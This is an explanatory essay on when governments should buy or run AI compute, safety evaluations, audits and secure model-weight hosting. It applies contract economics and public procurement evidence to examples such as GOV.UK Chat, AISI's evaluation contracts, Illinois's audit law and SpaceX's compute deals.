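# Contracting out AI compute and safety-critical services to private providers

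## What is contracted out in AI, and who buys from whom?

Contracting out means paying an outside organisation to do work that the buyer could, in principle, do with its own staff and equipment. A British example is GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers the public's questions from government web pages. The official record, *GOV.UK Chat*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), states that the department's Government Digital Service (GDS) rents computing from Amazon and runs Anthropic's Claude model on it. It also states that GDS tested the chatbot's defences against misuse with the AI Security Institute (AISI).

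AISI also belongs to DSIT, so the ministry had its own testers. Another government team, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, took part too, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Companies supplied the chips and the model, as they usually do. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable new AI models in 2024, according to a Stanford University count cited in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy report in *The Compute Coalition* (2026). Governments can still build data centres and hire testers, and economics helps explain when that is better than buying.

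Some of what governments buy is safety-critical, meaning that its failure or misuse could let an AI system cause serious harm. For example, people could die if a test missed a model's ability to help someone design a pathogen, whereas a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat about childcare would only inconvenience a parent.

### Three groups of services

Compute is the processing capacity of specialised chips. Buyers usually rent it by the hour or reserve it in bulk from a cloud company, which owns and runs the data centre. The UK's AI Research Resource, for instance, consists of two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, and the government wants to add rented capacity for researchers, small firms and public bodies. Under the plan in DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), one supplier would hold the main contract and subcontract to several cloud companies. According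 to the tender documents on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, the contract would be worth up to £250 million over up to four years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that one 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so the whole contract would pay for about two months of such a facility. They consider a data centre of that size now too small to train the most advanced models.

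Evaluation and audit form another group. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit checks whether a developer's safety claims and practices meet a stated standard, so an auditor must examine the company as well as the model. The organisations that do this work, here called evaluators, often sell more than tests. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has hired a consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI to study whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year job in which the consortium will run workshops on how such harm could come about, propose thresholds of concern, build the tests, attack models to see whether their safeguards hold, and brief the Commission on new developments. The AI Office is buying advice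 about which dangers to look for as well as measurements of them. Governments also pay for the science that evaluations rely on. For example, a contract on Find a Tender (2026) gives the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, £10.5 million before tax for a Centre for AI Measurement.

The remaining safety-relevant services are secure hosting, monitoring for misuse and incident investigation. Secure hosting protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals a copy of them can run the model. Monitoring means watching how people use a system to catch those who try to cause harm with it. Incident investigation means finding out what happened after a system has caused harm or nearly caused it.

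An agency can contract out hosting and keep safety monitoring in-house. Amazon hosts Claude for GOV.UK Chat in an account that GDS controls, while GDS uses limited data to detect and investigate malicious use, according to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into harmful or inappropriate answers during two pilots, and that the safeguards stopped all of them. Public bodies also contract out safety work, and the contracts can be small. In December 2025 DSIT awarded £348,959 for six months' work on methods that would let AISI monitor the risks of advanced AI in critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2026).

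### Three contractual relationships

One testing firm might check a ministry's own chatbot, examine a commercial model for a regulator, and test that same model for the company that built it. The tests could be the same in each case, but the firm's incentives would differ because they depend on who pays it, who can dismiss it and who suffers if it does the job badly.

A government agency that buys for its own use is in the same position as any other customer. It pays, and it can end the contract or let it lapse. The US Department of Veterans Affairs did this in January 2023 with SoKat, a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. Officials told GAO that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Bad work harms the agency's own service and the people who depend on it, and staff have a fair chance of noticing because they use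 the product. International bodies also buy this way. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded €180 million to four providers for cloud services for EU institutions and agencies, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system*.

When a government or international body buys for a public purpose, it pays for work that mainly benefits others. One example is AISI's contract for research and evaluations on the hacking and autonomous abilities of AI models. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the ministry chose Rethink Priorities UK from 18 bidders, giving quality 70 percent of the marks and price 20 percent. It first estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million but signed for £5 million. Another example is the AI Office's tender for technical help, which came to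 €9.08 million in six lots, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. One lot, on risks to society, went to the consultancy Technopolis Group.

In these contracts the public body pays the evaluator and can dismiss it, and the developer whose model is being tested has no say. But if the tests miss a danger, the harm falls on the public, perhaps in other countries, and the buyer may learn of the mistake only after an accident. The power to dismiss is also weaker when there are few replacements. A contract to review AISI's risk methods drew a single tender in October 2025, and Find a Tender lists the ground for awarding it directly as an absence of competition for technical reasons. SecureBio (2026), which specialises in biological threats, holds evaluation contracts from both the AI Office and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so two governments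 may be relying on the same people for checks that each believes are independent.

The most confusing arrangement is the one in which a developer hires the evaluator and a regulator relies on the result. Illinois has written this arrangement into law. From January 2028, developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and explains each deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and publish a redacted copy.

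The developer pays the auditor and can hire a different one the following year. The state needs an honest report more than the developer does, but it is not the auditor's client. A careless audit would hurt the people the law is meant to protect from catastrophe, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Illinois has tried to limit the conflict of interest. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Neither rule stops a developer from choosing an auditor known for leniency. Some reformers would limit the choice to evaluators that a government has approved, called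 independent verification organizations (IVOs).

Developers can pay for audits without choosing the auditors. The Illinois agency may charge large developers a fee, divided among them, to cover the cost of administering the act. A state could fund audits in the same way and appoint the auditors itself, so that developers could not dismiss them.

### Basic terms of contract economics

Economists have a small set of terms for problems between buyers and providers, and the GAO review gives real examples of many of them. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four US agencies in depth, covering 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to early 2025. It did not choose a representative sample, so the purchases show that these problems occur but not how often.

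An incomplete contract does not cover every situation that may arise. To save time, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought an AI tool for disaster planning through an existing contract, then found that it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. All long contracts are incomplete to some degree, but AI widens the gaps because vendors keep updating their models while a contract runs. Buyers will also struggle to write good performance into a contract if they cannot define it, and officials at the US standards institute, NIST, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests of AI do not yet exist.

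Residual control rights are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. FEMA did not obtain certain data rights when it bought a system for spotting storm damage in aerial images, so it could not share the system's output with state and federal partners. Who holds these rights can matter a great deal, as it did in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the military uses of Claude.

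A switching cost is the money, time and service a buyer loses by changing provider. In June 2026 DSIT (2026) gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue its security support at AISI, saying the work needed "immediate continuity". The notice does not give a price for the interruption DSIT wanted to avoid, but such an interruption is still a switching cost.

A buyer is locked in when it cannot leave a provider at an acceptable cost. An agency that has built its software, tests and security approvals around one company's model may be locked in even if its contract lets it leave at a month's notice. If moving would cost £2 million, the current provider can charge up to £2 million more than an equally good rival, in total over the time the agency still needs the service, before the agency would save money by leaving.

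Hold-up occurs when one party demands better terms after the other has made investments that are worth little outside the deal. Vendors of targeting software for a new US Army combat vehicle proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army had not yet committed itself and turned the proposal down. The same demand would have been hold-up if the Army had already built its fleet around the software. Providers can also be held up, for example when a cloud company builds a secure data centre to one government's specification and the government then asks for a discount.

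In April 2025 the White House budget office directed US agencies to include terms on data, intellectual property and vendor lock-in in their AI contracts. A year later GAO found that the four agencies it examined were still not systematically recording lessons from their earlier AI purchases. Officials at all four said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

### How much governments spend

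Official totals are hard to find. In March 2026, a member of the UK Parliament asked for the value of all departments' AI contracts since July 2024, and the minister referred them to the public contract databases (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The usable figures come from outside analysts, who count different things.

*Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, gives two totals for the United States. Obligations, the money that agencies have legally committed, were $7.2 billion in 2026. Potential value, what the contracts would be worth if agencies took up every option and spent to every ceiling, was $91.8 billion, nearly 13 times as much. The gap is unsurprising given how agencies buy. In July 2025, for example, the Department of Defense signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a $200 million ceiling, which limits spending without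 committing the department to spend that much.

The Department of Defense accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026), by the same three researchers, reports that the count covers 1,743 contracts at 28 of the government's 441 agencies. Both articles put the growth in obligations since 2024 at 966 percent, but one starts from $675 million and the other from $355 million. Only the $675 million figure fits the percentage.

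*UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) counts 2,224 UK contracts worth £5.2 billion between January 2018 and October 2026. About £1.5 billion to £1.6 billion of that was awarded in 2026, already a record year. Piggott works for Tussell, a company that sells procurement data, and the tracker includes any contract with an AI-related keyword in its title or description. Microsoft's £1 billion supercomputing deal with the Met Office, the national weather service, makes up almost a fifth of the total. The figures record value at the time of award, and some deals run for several years, as Computing's *UK government has awarded £573m in AI contracts this year* points out. They therefore cannot be compared with American obligations as if both measured a year's spending.

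Totals depend heavily on how AI contracts are defined. For 2025, the tracker shows 520 contracts worth £1.18 billion, while Tussell's *Public Sector AI Market Analysis 2026* (Pollard, 2026) reports 435 worth £699 million. On either count, independent tests of dangerous capabilities make up a very small share of government spending on AI. AISI's £5 million evaluation contract, one of the larger ones on record, is less than 1 percent of the UK total for the year DSIT signed it.

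## When is it better to buy a service than to run it publicly?

If a government could write a complete contract, it would get the same work from a company as from its own staff, because it could specify every task and refuse to pay for anything less. Real contracts leave some decisions unspecified, so it matters who makes them. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, turned this idea into a model of when to contract out. They had prisons in mind, but the model fits any service whose quality is hard to specify in a contract.

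### How the model works

A manager runs a facility, such as a prison, for the government. Under private provision, the manager is a contractor and controls the facility. Under public provision, the manager is a government employee and the government controls the facility. In both cases, a contract sets out a basic service and a price.

The manager can also make changes that the contract does not mention. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but damages quality by b(e), as when a prison hires cheaper guards. Effort i on improving quality is worth β(i) to the public, net of the cost of delivering the improvement. Both kinds of effort are measured in money, so one unit costs 1. The government can see these changes but could not prove them in court, so a contract cannot reward or forbid them.

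Society does best when each kind of effort continues until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost. If c′(e) is the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and b′ and β′ are defined in the same way, this means c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1.

A contractor can cut costs without anyone's permission. It keeps the whole saving while the public bears the damage, so it cuts until c′(e) = 1, which is too much whenever the cuts do harm. Improving quality is less profitable because the government owes only the agreed price. The contractor has to negotiate for more, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally, so the contractor stops improving quality too early, at β′(i)/2 = 1.

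A public manager needs the government's approval for any change, and the government will weigh the damage against the saving. But the manager has less bargaining power than a private contractor, because the agency can hire a replacement and still use part of the manager's idea. In the model, λ is the share of the idea's value that the agency would lose if the manager left. The two sides split that share equally, so the manager receives only λ/2 of any gain and sets effort so that (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1. λ is 1 for an irreplaceable manager and 0 for one the agency could replace without loss, who therefore has no reason to try.

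### A worked example

Suppose that c(e) = 20√e, β(i) = 12√i and λ = 0.5. The square roots make returns diminish, so four times the effort brings only twice the result. One more unit of effort adds 10/√e to savings or 6/√i to quality.

In the first case, cost-cutting does no damage (b = 0). The contractor sets 10/√e = 1, which gives e = 100 and a saving of 200. It keeps half the gain from improving quality, so it sets 3/√i = 1, which gives i = 9 and an improvement worth 36. The surplus after subtracting effort is 200 − 100 + 36 − 9 = 127.

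The public manager keeps a quarter of any gain. Setting 2.5/√e = 1 gives e = 6.25 and a saving of 50, and setting 1.5/√i = 1 gives i = 2.25 and an improvement worth 18. The surplus is 50 − 6.25 + 18 − 2.25 = 59.5, less than half of what the contractor achieves. The best possible surplus is 136.

Now suppose each unit of effort spent on cutting costs also does one unit of damage (b = e). The contractor does not bear the damage, so it behaves as before, but the public loses 100 and the surplus falls to 27. The public manager now sets ¼(10/√e − 1) = 1, which gives e = 4, a saving of 40 and damage of 4. The surplus under public management is 40 − 4 − 4 + 18 − 2.25 = 47.75.

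| | Contractor, no damage | Public, no damage | Contractor, b = e | Public, b = e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on cutting costs | 100 | 6.25 | 100 | 4 |
| Saving | 200 | 50 | 200 | 40 |
| Damage to quality | 0 | 0 | 100 | 4 |
| Effort on quality | 9 | 2.25 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Quality improvement | 36 | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| Surplus | 127 | 59.5 | 27 | 47.75 |

Changing only the damage from cost-cutting reverses the ranking. The ranking switches when each unit of cost-cutting effort does about 0.77 units of damage. At that point the contractor's cuts still save 200 and destroy only 77, so contracting out can be the worse choice even when the cuts save far more than they destroy.

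The example also shows why people disagree about the quality of private services. The contractor always has lower costs, but quality is 36 above the basic service when the cuts are harmless and 64 below it when they are harmful. Under public provision, quality is 18 or 14 above the basic service.

Hart and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. Contracting out is better when cost-cutting does little harm, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives. Public provision is better when the damage nearly cancels the savings, provided that quality improvements matter little or that public staff have almost as much reason to make them as a contractor would. On this basis they favour private rubbish collection, where a careless crew does little harm. They also favour private weapons production, because a government can specify what a weapon must do and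 then test it. They argue against private prisons, especially maximum-security ones, because no contract can say exactly when a guard may use force.

The model leaves out competition for users. If parents can judge schools and move their children, a school that cuts quality loses income, so it has more reason to maintain quality. Patients find it harder to judge a hospital. The public is in an even weaker position with AI safety testing, because people do not choose the tester and would rarely know if it had done a poor job.

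### Paying for what is easy to measure

Some damage to quality comes from how a contract pays. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among tasks, some easier to measure than others. In their model, the joint gain to employer and worker is the benefit of the work minus the cost of the effort and a charge for risk. The charge grows with stronger incentives and noisier measurements, because both make pay depend more on luck.

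A bonus for one task draws effort away from other tasks. The harder those tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be. Sometimes the best contract pays a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist.

The main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests did not measure. In 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a teacher giving her classes the answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own rating.

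A firm that tests AI models could respond to incentives in the same way. Suppose an agency pays £1,000 for each completed test and nothing for following up a strange result. The firm loses money on every day it spends following one up, so the agency will get plenty of tests but little investigation. Stricter enforcement would not help, because the firm has done what the contract requires. Moving the work in-house would not help either if managers set their staff a target for completed tests. The agency could pay for time instead, or give the countable work and the investigative work to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers do best when they group tasks by how easy they are to measure and give strong incentives only to the people whose work is easy to measure.

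### Transaction costs

Transaction costs are the costs of making a deal, checking that both sides keep to it, and changing it when circumstances change. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that they explain why firms make some things and buy others. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) explains that markets work well for generic assets, which the supplier could sell to someone else and the buyer could find elsewhere. They work less well once either side has made an investment that exposes it to hold-up, because the two sides then depend on each other. If something important and unforeseen happens, two organisations have to bargain over it, whereas a manager inside one organisation can give an instruction.

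Hart and colleagues illustrate the problem by imagining that a company ran American foreign policy under contract. Whenever the government changed its policy toward another country, it would have to pay the company to carry out the new one. AI safety work carries some of the same risk, because an agency cannot list every danger worth testing for when it signs a contract. Those dangers change as models improve, and a longer contract will span more of these changes.

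Transaction costs justify public provision only if they are higher than the costs of managing the same work in-house. Williamson acknowledges that transaction costs got a bad name because people could use them to explain anything after the fact. The theory also fits some services better than others. When Dagdeviren and Robertson applied it to the choice between public and private water and sanitation, they found very little support for it in the sector's history or present state.

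### Evidence from city services and prisons

American cities allow a broader test of the theory because each decides how to provide dozens of services. Levin and Tadelis studied 1,043 cities and 41,227 combinations of city and service in *Contracting for Government Services* (2007), a working paper that became a journal article in 2010. City employees did all the work in 60 percent of cases, private contractors did at least some of it in 20 percent, and another public agency did it under contract in 12 percent.

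Twenty-three city managers rated 30 services on how hard it was to measure and monitor quality, how unpredictable the work was, and how hard it would be to replace a contractor. By their ratings, police work was the hardest service to contract for, and vehicle towing and meter reading were the easiest.

Cities mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Services that were one standard deviation more difficult, a typical gap between services, were about eight percentage points less likely to be privately contracted. That is roughly two-fifths of the average rate of about 20 percent. Cities were also less likely to use contractors for services where managers expected residents to react strongly to poor quality.

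Legal services were an exception. Managers rated them hard to specify, yet cities often bought them from private firms. Levin and Tadelis suggest this is because lawyers usually charge for their time, so a city does not need to define good legal work in advance. Paying by the hour could also make it easier to buy research or investigation, though it gives a firm no reason to finish quickly.

The study shows how cities choose, and their choices are not always the right ones. Cities that contracted out 10 percent more of their services spent about 3 percent less per resident, but Levin and Tadelis had no measure of quality to compare with the saving and do not claim that contracting caused it. They also could not tell which difficulty mattered most, because services that were hard to monitor were usually also unpredictable and hard to switch.

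Research on Mississippi's prisons comes closer to measuring the effect of contracting itself. Mukherjee (2021), in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, examined 26,593 sentences that began between 1996 and 2004. The state paid private prisons a daily fee for each occupied bed and required them to be at least 10 percent cheaper than public ones. It sent different kinds of prisoners to the two systems, which would distort a simple comparison, so Mukherjee used the dates on which private prisons opened, expanded or closed. The state filled new private beds within two weeks, so a prisoner's chance of going to a private prison depended partly on how many beds happened to open during the sentence.

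On this comparison, prisoners who spent time in private prisons served about 90 extra days. A second estimate put the difference at 4.8 percent of the sentence. The extra days used up half of the state's expected savings. Mukherjee found no clear effect on reoffending within three years, but the estimate was imprecise, ranging from 5.7 percentage points lower to 9.1 points higher.

The likely cause was discipline. About 46 percent of private prisoners received at least one citation for breaking prison rules, compared with 18 percent of public prisoners, and parole boards consider citations. A gap of 9 to 14 percentage points remained after Mukherjee adjusted for differences between the prisoners. This evidence is weaker because the disciplinary records began in 2000, after most of the new beds had opened. Private prisons may have issued citations to keep their beds full, but the gap could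 also reflect worse conditions or stricter monitoring in private prisons, or public guards ignoring offences.

Mississippi chose its contractors by their daily price but did not control how many days it paid for. An agency that buys AI testing by the day could make the same mistake.

### Which AI services pass the tests?

These theories and studies suggest three tests for any service: whether the buyer can specify good quality, observe the quality it gets, and replace the provider. The evidence comes from other fields, so applying it to AI takes some judgement.

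Raw compute is well suited to contracting out. A buyer can specify the type and number of chips, the network speed and the downtime it will accept, then run a standard job to see whether it gets them. A cloud company may economise on staff or buildings, but it will struggle to hide a slow or unreliable machine. Better chips and data centres are also valuable, and private firms have strong reasons to develop them. Compute is therefore closer to weapons production than to prisons, and governments should normally buy it. The main difficulty is replacing the provider. An agency that rents standard chips by the hour can leave easily, but one that has commissioned a data centre to its own design has made the kind of specific investment Williamson warns about.

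Secure hosting of model weights is harder to buy well. A contract can require locked rooms, staff vetting and access logs, but these rules do not guarantee that the host will be careful. Prison contracts have the same weakness. The American Correctional Association has 463 standards for prisons, and Hart and colleagues found that they usually require a written policy on a subject without specifying what the policy should say. Poor security is also hard to detect. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a year without a known theft is weak evidence that security is good. The buyer can hire people to attempt a break-in, but they will find only the weaknesses they look for. A buyer who changes hosts also has to trust the old host to delete its copy.

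The possible damage is also far larger than the saving. The model assumes one more unit of cost-cutting never does more harm than it saves. Hart and colleagues note that real cuts might break this assumption, for example if a prison failed to train its guards. If each unit of effort in the worked example did two units of damage, the contractor's surplus would be −73, while public provision would still yield 40.75. The result would be much worse if a host saved a few salaries and lost a dangerous model.

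Hart and colleagues argue against private armies partly because a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but might have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a company. It might face the same delay with a company that hosts AI model weights whose theft could lead to a catastrophe, so the government should control access and monitoring for such models with its own staff. It could still rent the building and the machines, since Hart and colleagues' model is concerned with control of the facility rather than legal ownership. For ordinary AI models, a large cloud company may well provide better security than a ministry could.

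An agency can safely buy routine testing, which means running a fixed set of tests in the same way on many models, once good tests exist. It can describe the procedure, repeat a sample of the tests, and give the work to another firm if the results do not match. In many areas, however, good tests do not exist. The US Department of Defense lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that fixed benchmarks and short-term tests reveal little about how systems perform in the real world. A contractor can therefore run exactly the tests an agency ordered and still leave it with a false sense of safety.

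Open-ended searches for dangerous capabilities do worst on the tests. The agency cannot specify what the searchers should find, because it is paying them to discover dangers that nobody has thought of. If they report finding nothing, the model may be safe or they may not have looked hard enough. A firm could save money by using junior staff or stopping early, and its report might look much the same. The firm may also be difficult to replace, as AISI's single-bidder contract suggests.

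Yet these searches also depend heavily on new ideas, and in the model a contractor has more reason to produce them than a public employee does. When both the possible damage and the value of innovation are large, the model does not show whether contracting out is better. Hart and colleagues find the same uncertainty with schools and rely on competition to resolve it, but competition helps less when buyers cannot judge the result. The best compromise is probably for the agency to lead the search itself and hire outside specialists by the day, much as cities hire lawyers. Its own staff would work alongside the specialists and could see how hard they looked.

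### What if the state lacks staff and speed?

All of this assumes that a government could do the work itself, because the model starts public and private managers with the same basic service and leaves out differences in skill. In AI, that assumption overstates what the government can do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) found that most of the critical expertise for responding to AI-related national security crises lies outside the US government. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports that federal hiring is slow and that pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers.

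In the worked example, public provision leads by 20.75 when cost-cutting does damage. That lead would disappear if the agency's basic service were worth 21 less than the contractor's, because its staff were less skilled or took too long to start. It would also disappear if λ fell below about 0.24, because public staff would then have too little reason to improve anything.

Scarce expertise should raise λ, since an agency cannot easily replace a good AI specialist. But a pay ceiling prevents the agency from rewarding specialists, so they don't gain from being irreplaceable. If public managers could bargain as if they were irreplaceable (λ = 1), the public surplus would be about 71 instead of 47.75. Higher pay for a few specialists could therefore be worth a good deal, if it came with some reward for good ideas.

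A shortage of expertise also makes governments worse at buying. Officials on one Department of Veterans Affairs project struggled to write criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical experts at that stage, according to k4i's *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong*, a summary of the GAO review. Moynihan notes in *Procurement, Capacity and Soverignity* that the US federal government spends about $750 billion a year on procurement, twice what it spends on its employees, yet contractors and the people who manage them have received far less political attention.

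A detention centre in New Jersey shows what can happen when a buyer is weak. The company ESMOR won the contract from the US immigration service with a low bid that assumed low wages. Hart and colleagues report that it hired former warehouse guards and broke the contract's training requirements. The immigration service had officials on site but did not do all it could to enforce the contract. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

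Speed is a better argument for buying, particularly in an emergency, when an agency cannot spend months recruiting. But a rushed purchase can go wrong, as happened with FEMA's disaster-planning tool. An agency that expects to need outside help quickly can identify the experts and agree on terms before a crisis.

Governments usually have options between buying everything and running everything, and the Niskanen Center's *You Can't Contract Out the Compass* calls the either-or framing unhelpfully reductive. A government that cannot hire enough people to test every model may still be able to hire enough to repeat some of a contractor's tests, question its methods and recognise a poor report. It should hire those people first, because without them it cannot run a safety service well or tell whether it has bought a good one.

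## How do AI services differ from electricity and other commodity infrastructure?

Electricity is a commodity, meaning that its units are interchangeable, its price is easy to look up, and its supplier is indifferent to how customers use it. A ministry can buy it without knowing who generated it. Commodities are easy to contract out because buyers can describe them in a few words and replace a bad supplier quickly.

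Compute is close to a commodity when an agency rents a few standard chips. Large clusters of chips are much less like a commodity, and AI models are even less like one.

### How compute compares with a commodity

Two chips of the same model are as alike as two barrels of the same crude oil, but data centres contain many models. The research group Epoch AI converts them into a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as 2.53 H100s. The conversion works like a grade for grain or oil, but it reflects only each chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. Memory and networking also matter, especially for training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange results and the slowest ones hold up the rest.

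SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, ran into this problem at its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. The site has more than 220,000 chips of three kinds, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Tom's Hardware reports that the mixture made the site inefficient for training Grok and better suited to inference (running a finished model). Skilled engineers can overcome some of these differences. Anthropic, for example, uses chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but a small testing agency that wrote its software for Nvidia chips would find it hard to use the others.

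Prices are also hard to see. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, took the preliminary view that private deals between two parties account for most of the market's value and that their terms usually stay secret.

Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* compares AI with earlier networks. The big cloud companies can see which AI applications are succeeding, and they already sell software that competes with their customers' products. Railways charged by weight and distance, and electricity companies by the kilowatt-hour. They could not see which customers were making the most money, and they could not easily go into farming or manufacturing themselves.

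Kshirsagar's history also shows that the older suppliers' indifference came partly from the law. Electricity seems neutral today partly because governments required its suppliers to act neutrally. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but nearly two decades passed before it restrained the railways effectively. Regulators also had to stop railways from using their power to take over their customers' businesses.

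### What Anthropic and Google agreed to pay SpaceX

SpaceX disclosed two of these private deals in 2026 while preparing to go public. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips, Verdict reported. Anthropic's deal covers about 325,000 chips across two sites, according to the amended filing quoted in *SpaceX*, from the investment newsletter robonomics.

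Dividing each monthly fee by the number of chips and by 730 hours, the average month, gives the price per chip-hour.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Nvidia chips | about 325,000 | about 110,000 |
| Price per chip-hour | $5.27 | $11.46 |
| Estimated H100 equivalents | 516,000 | 278,000 |
| Price per H100-equivalent hour | $3.32 | $4.53 |

Google pays more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic, but the chips are not the same. brianosh, in *Signs*, treats the per-chip gap as the final verdict that compute is not a commodity. robonomics estimates that about 200,000 of Anthropic's chips are H100s or the similar H200s, and 125,000 are GB200s or later. If all of Google's are GB200s, Epoch AI's conversion gives the figures in the last two rows, and Google's price is only a little over a third higher. This is a rough estimate because SpaceX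 has not published the mix.

Chip type probably does not explain everything. If Anthropic paid Google's price for its newer chips, only about $1.40 an hour would be left for each of the older ones. Yet contract rents for H100s hit their low of around $1.70 in October 2025, and brianosh reports that they had risen 38 percent by July 2026.

Networking and storage could account for some of the remaining gap, because the fees cover whole systems. Anthropic's deal includes high-speed networking and a very large amount of storage, while Google's is described as including processors, memory and "other related components". Google may also be getting better connections between its chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company, lists GB200s in tightly linked racks at about $10.50 per chip-hour, close to what Google pays.

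The length of the contracts explains little. Both run until mid-2029, but after an initial period either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so each guarantees only about six months of business. For Google, that is about $5.5 billion out of a possible $30 billion.

Timing is a more likely explanation. According to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026), SpaceX described the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity, so it had little to lose by accepting a lower price. Google said in Business Insider's *Google to Pay SpaceX $920 Million a Month for Compute Capacity* (2026) that it needed chips to meet demand for its Gemini Enterprise service. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, reports that large amounts of compute that will be available soon sell for up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. By that measure, robonomics puts Google's price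 at $44 billion to $50 billion and Anthropic's at about $25 billion.

Delay is expensive for data centre owners too. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner $543 million, more than the $441 million cost of doubling its electricity price.

The price per chip-hour is easy to miscalculate. ActuIA, an AI news site, estimated that Anthropic was paying $7.78 because it counted only the chips at Colossus 1. It also points out that the fee reserves capacity whether or not Anthropic uses it. If the chips sat idle 30 percent of the time, each chip-hour used would cost $7.53 instead of $5.27. A government comparing offers should therefore estimate how much of the capacity it will use and ask every supplier to quote for the same chips, network and start date.

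### Auctions that could make compute tradable

Many commodities were once hard to trade. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, notes that oil futures required agreed standards such as Brent and West Texas Intermediate. Compute could have similar standards, based on chip model, network speed, location and reliability.

Paul Milgrom won a Nobel Prize in 2020 for his research on auctions. His company, Auctionomics, is working with OneChronos, which builds electronic exchanges, on combinatorial auctions for compute, where buyers can bid for packages of items.

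Suppose a data centre is selling computing time on Monday and Tuesday. A laboratory needs 48 unbroken hours and would pay $100,000 for both days, but nothing for one. Two other buyers would pay $45,000 and $40,000 for one day each. If the data centre held a separate auction for each day, the laboratory might win Monday, lose Tuesday and waste its money, so it might not bid. In a combinatorial auction, the laboratory can make a single bid for both days. The exchange accepts the combination of bids with the highest total value, so the laboratory's $100,000 bid beats the other two buyers' combined $85,000.

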